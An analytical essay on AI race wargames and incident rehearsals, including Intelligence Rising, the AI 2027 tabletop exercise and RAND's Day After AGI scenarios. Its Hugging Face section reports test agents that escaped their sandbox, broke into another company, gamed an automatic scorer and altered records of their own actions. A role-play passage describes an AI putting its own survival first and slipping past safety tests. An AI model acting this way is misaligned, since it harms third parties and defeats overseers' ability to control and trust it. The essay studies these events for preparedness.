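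Players also need to know what their actor wants and how much they are allowed to learn about the others. In *AGI development role playing game*, a home-made variant of Intelligence Rising, the organisers give each group goals, resources and weaknesses that it must keep secret. Groups that can't see each other's goals may race against a threat that doesn't exist, when sharing those goals might have led to a deal in minutes.

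The length of a turn determines which events players see. A turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years, so a 30-day halt would take up about 4% of the turn, and the facilitator might not mention it. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a turn represents one to three months, so the same halt could last a whole turn. Long turns also give governments time to pass a law before anyone else can respond.

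When teams can run research projects in secret, they can cheat without being seen. Each team has to guess whether its rivals are keeping to an agreement, and a suspicious team may break it first. If every project is public, teams can see a rival breaking the agreement and respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this could be because teams inevitably build armies in public but can often build cyber power in private.

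Changing a game's winning conditions can reverse a sensible player's choice. In an invented example, a player runs a trailing firm that has a 20% chance of finishing first if it tests its AI and a 60% chance if it skips the tests. Either firm's AI has a 90% chance of being safe if tested and a 50% chance if not, and the rival always tests. If the player wins only by finishing first with a safe system, testing gives a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of winning and skipping the tests gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the player skips them. If the player also wins when the rival finishes first with a safe system, testing gives 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 90% and skipping gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%, so the player tests.

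Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' actions. A facilitator can rely on judgement, apply fixed rules or roll dice, and most AI games mix the three. With judgement, players can try anything, but the facilitator's beliefs determine what works. With dice, the facilitator at least has to set odds before seeing the result. Larger wargames use a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Having a white cell matters most when players doubt the facilitator's neutrality.

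Lack of time limits the quality of these judgements. One player who had tried both a 90-minute AI game and an AI Futures session of more than six hours thought the short game might have taught about as much. In both, the player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies instead of the game master's quick calls. Gruetzemacher, however, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* that his team had tried hard to shorten its own game from the usual four to five hours and that this "just doesn't work", although a three-hour version exists.

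### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began *Intelligence Rising* in 2017 as an unstructured role-play in which the facilitator decided nearly everything. The first complete set of rules followed in 2019, and an online version in 2020. According to the project's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, its purpose is to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI's gradual development.

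Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. It also has a supply of AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power combined.

Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and assigns its talent to projects. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, from a treaty to a naval blockade, but with only two per turn they have to prioritize. The projects are on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. In the online version, the tree has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments.

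The fourth and highest level of the tree contains two kinds of what the designers call radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is a broad collection of AI services. When a team deploys either, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it is safe. Teams can prepare by researching safety technologies, but the facilitator normally still rolls even if the teams have kept an agreement to wait for safe AI.

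According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, a team wins by safely developing transformative AI. It also wins if one of its four scores stays at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if somebody deploys transformative AI without sufficient safety measures or if "global stability", which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

### One turn

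The following opening turn applies the briefing's rules to moves that Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly give as examples. The dice results are invented.

1. **Negotiation.** Alphabet asks the US government for more visas for foreign researchers. China and Tencent sit down together and plan as one team.
2. **Commitment.** Each team submits its actions without seeing the others'. At least one of the two must be public. The US government grants the visas. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa and assigns three units of talent to a general language model. Tencent recruits through its video games. China publicly invests in chip factories and secretly orders its hackers to copy Alphabet's research.
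3. **Resolution.** The facilitator resolves all the actions together with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's three dice give it a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. It rolls a 5 and gets its model. China rolls two dice, which give a chance of about 56%, and one of them shows a 6. The facilitator tells only the Chinese team what its hackers have copied.
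4. **Consequences.** The model attracts another unit of talent to Alphabet. It also unlocks a text-completion product, which would add to the budget, and automated propaganda, which would add to soft power. The facilitator describes how the world has changed in the two years.

In the second turn, Alphabet plans as though it alone had the model. If a team builds the propaganda tool, the facilitator may introduce a "concern", a harmful side effect that lowers stability unless some team uses an action to address it. Each game has four to six rounds of about half an hour, so a government gets 8 to 12 policy actions in total to deal with elections, rivals, alliances and every concern the companies' products create.

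### What the facilitators saw

The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. The study relies on the recollections of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the games. Facilitators were supposed to complete a form about the main events after each game, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each of the three their own forms as a reminder. The three facilitators separately listed insights and recurring events, then met to sort these into groups.

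In many games, more than one team reached transformative AI in the final turn. Each system then needed its own safety roll, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, there was a 49% chance that two systems would both be safe and a 34% chance that three would.

Espionage was common from the first turns. Governments and companies hacked rivals, and some states bribed employees. Late in the game, the bloc that trailed in AI research often led in cyber power, so it could steal what the other had developed. The victims had frequently spent several turns on research without protecting it. A theft in the last turn could instantly bring the two blocs level.

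Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and defections were common. When teams made an agreement, the facilitator could tell them how hard it would be to cheat, then secretly ask each one whether it would comply. At least one team usually defected. Teams made other deals in hurried negotiations near the end, and these collapsed into cyber or military conflict within minutes. Agreements worked best when teams had spent years of simulated time building trust and had a strong verification system.

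No team delayed deployment of transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice. Some players paused before anyone reached transformative AI. Those pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues think they may be less realistic.

Governments mostly reacted to problems that existing products had caused. Some were still discussing misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI. By the fourth turn, stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3.

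### What the rules contribute

The game's design partly produced several of these patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create concerns unless governments acted early. The finding that governments fall behind therefore mainly shows that players rarely overcame this design in the few actions they had. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent research into AI regulation, but the study leaves out games that used it. Players who had the policy tree might have made more inventive policies.

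The refusal to delay deployment is weaker evidence about human behaviour than it seems, even though many players knew and cared about AI safety, because the game's rules discourage waiting. A team that waits gives up its clearest way to win, and the briefing offers no victory for a stable world without transformative AI. Teams must also assign all their talent every turn to new technologies, capabilities or products. Avin and colleagues had earlier noticed that players in almost all games kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear, but a rule like that would have left them little choice.

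Agreements made late in the game face a similar problem. Players know roughly when the game will end, and a team that cheats on the last turn can't be punished afterward, whereas real governments and firms expect to deal with each other again. Having more teams also makes it more likely that at least one will break an agreement. If four teams each independently have an 80% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Somebody can therefore defect in most games even if most players are honest.

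The rules also encourage espionage by allowing secret moves, giving each team a cyber score and counting a large lead in that score as a victory. But they do not require anyone to steal, and players in most versions of the game would be tempted to steal a valuable technology that they could copy. Espionage therefore probably depends less on the rules than the failure to delay deployment does. It is harder to judge how much the rules explain several teams reaching the top together. This can happen because a team publishes a breakthrough, but the facilitator can also introduce the breakthrough as an independent discovery.

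### What the facilitators and players contribute

The outcomes of many free-form actions depended on the facilitators' beliefs. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator could require extra dice rolls for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Chinese teams found nationalisation much easier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often gave China an advantage. Nationalisation may well be easier in China, but the games' results are not independent evidence of this, because the facilitators assumed it.

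The three facilitators co-designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They also shared lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. The study acknowledges all this, and that the facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. It gives few counts and instead uses phrases such as "in quite a few games", so readers often can't tell how many games lacked a given pattern. The facilitators probably remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, and 26 of the games have no form to check their memories against.

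The players were also unusual. They tended to be young, educated and affluent, and word of mouth brought in people already interested in AI risk. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in that risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This expertise makes many moves more realistic, but it may also explain why somebody championed AI safety in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest players' personal biases as one possible reason.

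The games' findings about China need particular caution because they show how the players imagine Chinese leaders behaving. Players usually portrayed China's government as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American one. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 27 were in Europe, seven in the United States and one in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even US citizens struggled to switch between presidents of different parties.

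Players representing China and its technology company often sat together and acted as one team, although the facilitators had presented them as separate. The rules didn't produce this behaviour, but it still reflects the players' beliefs about China.

The study mentions a separate evaluation that uses surveys and interviews to measure how the game influences participants. This can show whether their beliefs about AI change, but not whether those beliefs become more accurate. To test the patterns seen in the games, researchers could run matched games with and without a rule that counts stable delay as a victory, or give the same written moves to facilitators with different views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run their own games and compare the lessons, which would be a good start.

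The limits of the model also became clearer over time. The designers chose large companies for the game in 2019 and 2020, but smaller ones then led much of the field. However, the designers had also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly for drama, and actual progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

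The role-play behind *AI 2027* starts much closer to the critical decisions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version set in January 2028. A leading American company has built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. The players represent the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else.

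*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Steven Adler's account of a role-playing session with about a dozen people around a conference table. One person played the US president, another the chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values. He rolled an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

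| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time per turn | two years | one to three months |
| Pace of AI progress | depends on the teams' research and on dice | follows *AI 2027* in Adler's session |
| Who plays the AI | nobody | a participant |
| When dice settle whether the AI is a danger | at deployment | at the start |
| What players aim for | written winning conditions | whatever their character would realistically want |

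The two exercises differ most in how they treat the AI. In Intelligence Rising, it is a product, and a single roll at the end of the game determines whether it is safe, after everyone has made their choices. In the AI Futures exercise, it has motives from the beginning, and the humans can question it, test it or be deceived by it. This makes the exercise better suited to finding pitfalls, because it can show how safety tests fail, which a single roll would not reveal. In one session, American companies' tests looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which the AI's ethical limits ruled out anyway, so they missed that it was seeking power.

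The person playing the AI has to imitate something more intelligent than any human. Adler notes that a real superintelligence could probably improve on all his plans. The facilitator can compensate by letting weak plans succeed, but then the result depends on what the facilitator thinks a superintelligence could do. One participant described games in which AIs took effective control early by persuading people, but was unsure whether real systems would be that persuasive.

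Role-play without fixed winning conditions reduces the pressure to race for points, but it still depends on the organisers' assumptions. The pace in Adler's session came from *AI 2027*, so the players' actions could not show whether that pace was plausible. Earlier exercises also informed the writing of *AI 2027*, and its forecast then set the conditions for later ones, so the forecast and the exercises are not independent sources even if they agree.

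Changing one role can reverse the outcome. The same participant had played two variants. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power to bargain with and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal.

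The comparison suggests that a pause depends more on a worried government's leverage than on its concern. But it covers only two games, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for a deal early in the game. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. A forecaster could use the result to write a new pathway, but would need many more games, with different people on the Chinese team, before drawing a general conclusion.

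The organisers have had some opportunity to build up such a record. More than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part, according to a page from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Systematic notes on their choices would be more useful than more vivid accounts of individual sessions.

### Language models as players

Human role-play is slow and expensive, so organisers have begun to use language models. In a game from Contrary Research, each of five human teams secretly submits one to three actions, and an AI game master works out their combined result and describes the new state of the world. A model can process every move at once and give each team private feedback, which would take a human facilitator much longer. The outcome still depends on the adjudicator's assumptions, which are harder to question in the debrief when the adjudicator is a model.

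In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe to let language models take part in open-ended wargames. The models can advise human players, act as allies or enemies, invent events and judge outcomes. They can also play every role, so an organiser can run the same game many times.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025. Six people responded to a geopolitical scenario with help from AI assistants that had fixed temperaments, including "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Strategist". Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people answered the survey, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

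These answers support using models to suggest moves. They don't show that the moves were good, and there was no comparison group without assistants. The game also didn't test whether models could replace people, because humans made the decisions. Brennan and colleagues say they are not trying to replicate the expertise of human specialists.

Their preparations for the game provide more relevant evidence. Mistral 7B, a small model, often steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character should have preferred something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less. In an early trial, assistants the team had personalised for each participant behaved surprisingly alike. Both problems would matter in a simulated AI race. If one model played every government and company, its tendency to negotiate could produce a treaty in game after game, and an analyst might mistake a habit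 of the model for a finding about states. The same worry applies to the simulated experts on German energy policy.

Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up can help in a wargame, where the model has to invent believable events in fictional countries. That is true of a diplomatic insult or a leaked memo, but in an AI race the adjudicator also needs accurate estimates of how fast a company can obtain chips or how long a law takes to pass. A fluent invention can hide a mistake that changes the result.

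A direct test of whether models can stand in for people would give both the same roles, information and choices, then compare how often people and models chose each kind of move. It would need to compare the range of outcomes as well as the averages, because human groups vary. If 20 groups of officials split evenly between a deal and a blockade, while 20 runs of a model all end in a deal, the model has missed an outcome that half the human groups reached. The test would also need several models and different wordings of the instructions, to check that the result doesn't depend on a particular model or wording.

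Models are already useful for checking a game's design. An organiser can have them play it hundreds of times with different winning conditions, turn lengths or secrecy rules and see which changes alter the ending. If a pattern disappears when waiting counts as a victory, the organiser has reason to suspect that the rules caused it, before inviting any people. These runs don't show what people would do, so the organiser would still have to repeat the most important comparisons with human players.

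## Rehearsing a serious AI incident

An incident scenario covers hours or weeks, whereas a game about an AI race can cover ten years. The people in an incident scenario often have to act without knowing what caused the problem or whether it has stopped. Officials risk losing the power grid if they wait for proof, and retaliating against the wrong country if they act at once.

Players in a race game may misjudge their rivals' progress, but they know who their rivals are. In an incident, it may take days to learn who the adversary is, so the scenario's writer keeps one record of what really happened and another of what each person knows at each moment.

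### The parts of an incident scenario

An incident scenario has seven parts. The table applies them to the near miss in "Ordered withdrawal", the invented pathway in which an AI agent interferes with an electricity network.

| Part | What the writer decides | In "Ordered withdrawal" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | What goes wrong, and under what conditions | An agent finds a password and changes the network's settings. |
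| Detection | Who notices, and how soon | An engineer notices before the power fails. |
| Attribution | Who or what caused it, and who can prove it | Firm A has the evidence but blames the customer's set-up. |
| Containment | What has to stop, and who can stop it | The engineer disconnects one agent, but the model keeps running elsewhere. |
| Disclosure | Who tells whom, when and how much | Firm A reports one case out of 12. |
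| Spread | Where else the same fault exists | Eleven other customers have the problem. |
| Political response | What officials are able and willing to do | The regulator orders the model's withdrawal in October. |

The parts can overlap or change order. For example, a victim may announce an attack before anyone knows who caused it. It helps to give each part a date and a responsible person, because a delay in one part changes the choices in the next. If the engineer had noticed the agent an hour later, the first public sign might have been a blackout, and Firm A would have found it harder to pass the event off as a customer's mistake.

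How an AI incident spreads can matter more than how it starts. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI incidents to fires, which can begin with a neglected campfire or a burning factory. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected and leave little time to correct errors, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson thinks damaging incidents may become regular, with most far smaller than a global catastrophe. A scenario can therefore start with something trivial, provided the writer explains what it was connected to and why nobody stopped it in time.

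### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND used a format called "The Day After" to study nuclear proliferation, then applied it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the 1995 exercise, which was set in a hypothetical conflict between Iran and the United States. The organisers ran it six times in about five months and refined their ideas after each run.

The current series, "Day After AGI", applies the format to advanced AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to practise for those crises.

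A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so it is easy to repeat with different groups. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the US president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert describes a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants discuss a set of possible responses and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and review their first decisions. A notetaker records which judgements the decisions depended on, what capabilities participants wished they had, and what plans they thought someone should have written beforehand.

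By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the team. That works out at about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. The nine scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, and the reports on the last three cover 20 runs in total.

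### Robot Insurgency

In this scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories.

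RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the 12 people in the third run were analysts, most of them junior, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

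Attribution received so much attention partly because the organisers withheld the cause and invited participants to discuss it. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it shows that identifying the culprit quickly could greatly reduce the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the right response limits the damage to 10 units, the wrong one leads to 100, and each day of waiting adds 5. If officials are 60% sure of the culprit, acting immediately leads to expected damage of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Waiting seven days for proof leads to 10 + 7 × 5 = 45, which is hardly better. Finding proof in two days would reduce the damage to 20.

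Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Each of these measures required something the participants didn't have. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down all of them. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most people with those skills work for private companies. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that any response would depend on. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected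 data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Every group agreed that the second turn required cooperation with China and that the two governments should set up a private channel before any such crisis. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted citizens to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

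### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

The Two Moonshots scenario presents an AI race as a crisis in which US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario.

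Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also disagreed about what being first to AGI would mean. Those who thought it would give a decisive advantage supported more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China in exchange for an understanding with it. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Many also favoured investing in AI companies, loosening energy rules and giving developers access to sensitive government data.

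Participants probably held the beliefs behind these disagreements before they arrived, so a session's recommendations may depend largely on who takes part. Organisers could test this by asking participants about first-mover advantage beforehand and comparing their answers with their recommendations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups rush to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better systems for spotting outbreaks early.

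That preference makes sense under either view of AI, because faster detection helps against any new virus. A forecaster can be more confident in it than in the advice from Two Moonshots, which depended on a disputed belief.

### Exercises in Europe and Canada

In the European exercises, the government was partly responsible for the problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, developed the scenario, in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, the government would have to admit a failure and harm a company it had promoted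 as a national asset.

In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that has few safety limits and that anyone can download. The ministers can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. This tests a response well because it shows which measures work only when there is someone to negotiate with.

Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They therefore wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They had no independent way to judge the risk, so they had to rely on what the developer told them. Some wanted to share intelligence only with trusted allies, while others considered sharing it widely, even with possible adversaries.

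Canada's workshop dealt with longer-term possibilities. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 from three variables, which were the pace of progress, how well people could control AI, and the number of leading developers and the distance between them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe them:

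- **AI Stall:** capabilities hardly improve, and control gets better.
- **Precarious Precipice:** advanced AI short of human level makes society as a whole vulnerable.
- **Hypercompetition:** at least two actors control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls the only superintelligent system.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls one or more superintelligent systems.

The scenarios include incidents as causes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a stall unlikely but suggest that a major global cyber event or another catastrophe could cause one. They also recall that the United States turned against nuclear energy after the Three Mile Island accident. Because each scenario describes the world in 2030, the set can't show how officials would handle the first 48 hours of an attack. A forecaster could use a crisis exercise to study the days after an incident and then scenarios like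 these for the years that follow.

### What a rehearsal can show

Like the race games, these exercises show how particular people decide when given particular facts, not how likely those facts are. Every run of Viral Uplift includes a pandemic because RAND wrote one into the scenario. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

The exercises also can't show whether a response would work. RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that shuts down networks in the first turn and a group that does nothing both face the same rogue agents in the second. The exercises have no opposing team to exploit a weak plan, or dice rolls that could make a good one fail.

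A forecaster can still learn about political responses from a rehearsal. For example, if 20 groups had the same evidence about an incident, knowing how many recommended ordering the model off the market would help in estimating the chance that a government would do so. RAND's Robot Insurgency report records which issues came up in all the sessions and which came up in one or two, but doesn't count how many groups chose each response.

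Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as giving participants the ability to identify the attacker quickly. If the organisers assigned groups to the old and new versions at random, they could measure how much that ability changes decisions. The four existing runs don't allow this comparison, because the groups had different backgrounds and the organisers adjusted the scenario between runs. Many participants were also already interested in AI policy, whereas a real committee might include people who had never thought about it.

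### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to test how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents left their isolated test environment without authorisation and reached the internet.

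OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of the dates in this timeline:

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages through a shared system and reach the internet without permission. | One OpenAI team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the cyberattack test. They advise that it need not stop. | OpenAI's on-call staff |
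| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shuts the service down but resumes testing on 7 July. | OpenAI's responders, though the leaders in charge do not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face sees an intruder. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. | The public learns that an AI agent system was involved, but not whose. |
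| 19 July | A third alert sounds at OpenAI. | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence. | Both now know that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies its models publicly. | Everyone |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

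Neither company identified the culprit from its own records alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in an account at an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

The time to disclosure depends on which event starts the count. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counts about ten days from the break-in. By OpenAI's dates, the attack reached its most serious stage on 11 July, and the company told Hugging Face nine days later, on the same day it recognised its own role. The public announcement came 24 days after the June alert.

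The first announcement was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and made it public. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. Its full technical report followed on 26 August. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face also corrected its own account, changing the attack's duration and, on 30 July, details about the role of third parties.

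Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

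The two reports explain the motive differently. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers. The second explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for the agents' large effort to alter records of their own actions.

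OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July in their independent review, so the decisions to continue after the alert in June and to resume testing in July fell outside the main period they studied. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much those instructions contributed.

### What the exercises anticipated and missed

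The exercises correctly predicted that attribution would be uncertain at first. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to know whether an attack came from a state, criminals or an AI acting on its own, and whether it was deliberate. Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty in the real incident. Participants in the exercise were given the answer after one week, and the real companies found it after nine days.

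Shamir and colleagues published their findings on 1 July, ten days before the break-in at Hugging Face peaked. Their officials had complained of depending on the developer for information. The incident supports that complaint, since OpenAI controlled the records and the scope of the outside review. It also supports the RAND participants who wanted AI for cyberdefence, because Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware. The European scenario presents such a model only as a threat.

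The exercises started too late to include the most important decision. By the time a cabinet meets in one of RAND's scenarios, the attack has already happened. OpenAI's best opportunity to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, when on-call staff considered whether to stop a test. No minister was involved, and the staff may not have realised that the problem was more than technical. Some RAND sessions end by asking participants what could have been done beforehand, but that doesn't test what they would decide with only an early alert to go on.

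The source of the attack was also different. In the European exercises, criminals misuse a model that is already on sale, and in Robot Insurgency, the agents' origin remains unclear. At OpenAI, the danger came from a safety test of an unreleased model. Axios reports that the break-ins Anthropic and Meta later disclosed also happened during pre-release testing. A forecaster writing an incident scenario in late 2026 should therefore consider a developer's own tests as a possible starting point.

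OpenAI attributes the event to a combination of tasks that may have been impossible, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages that misled other agents. The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. This combination of causes fits Jackson's argument about normal accidents better than a single-cause explanation does. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. That figure comes from the developer and covers one test, but it suggests that a scenario should specify how people are using a model as well as how capable it is.

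The Robot Insurgency and the European findings contain little about corrections to early accounts of an incident. In RAND's format, an expert tells participants what happened, and they learn who did it in the second briefing. In July, both companies revised their accounts after other people had begun acting on them. An organiser could reproduce this by including a mistake in the first briefing and correcting it halfway through the discussion.

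Treating these differences as failed predictions would be unfair, because RAND designed its exercises for governments facing a national emergency, and the Hugging Face break-in was a smaller event that two companies largely handled themselves. If Jackson is right, however, smaller events will be much more common.

### Defining how severe an incident is

Officials in Europe wanted to know in advance when an AI incident becomes a crisis. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The possible results are "escalate", which calls for countries to coordinate; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; and "discard", which calls for no international response.

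The criteria form a sequence of questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident, such as military use, outside the scheme's scope?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
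5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If people narrowly avoided harm, did the event reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

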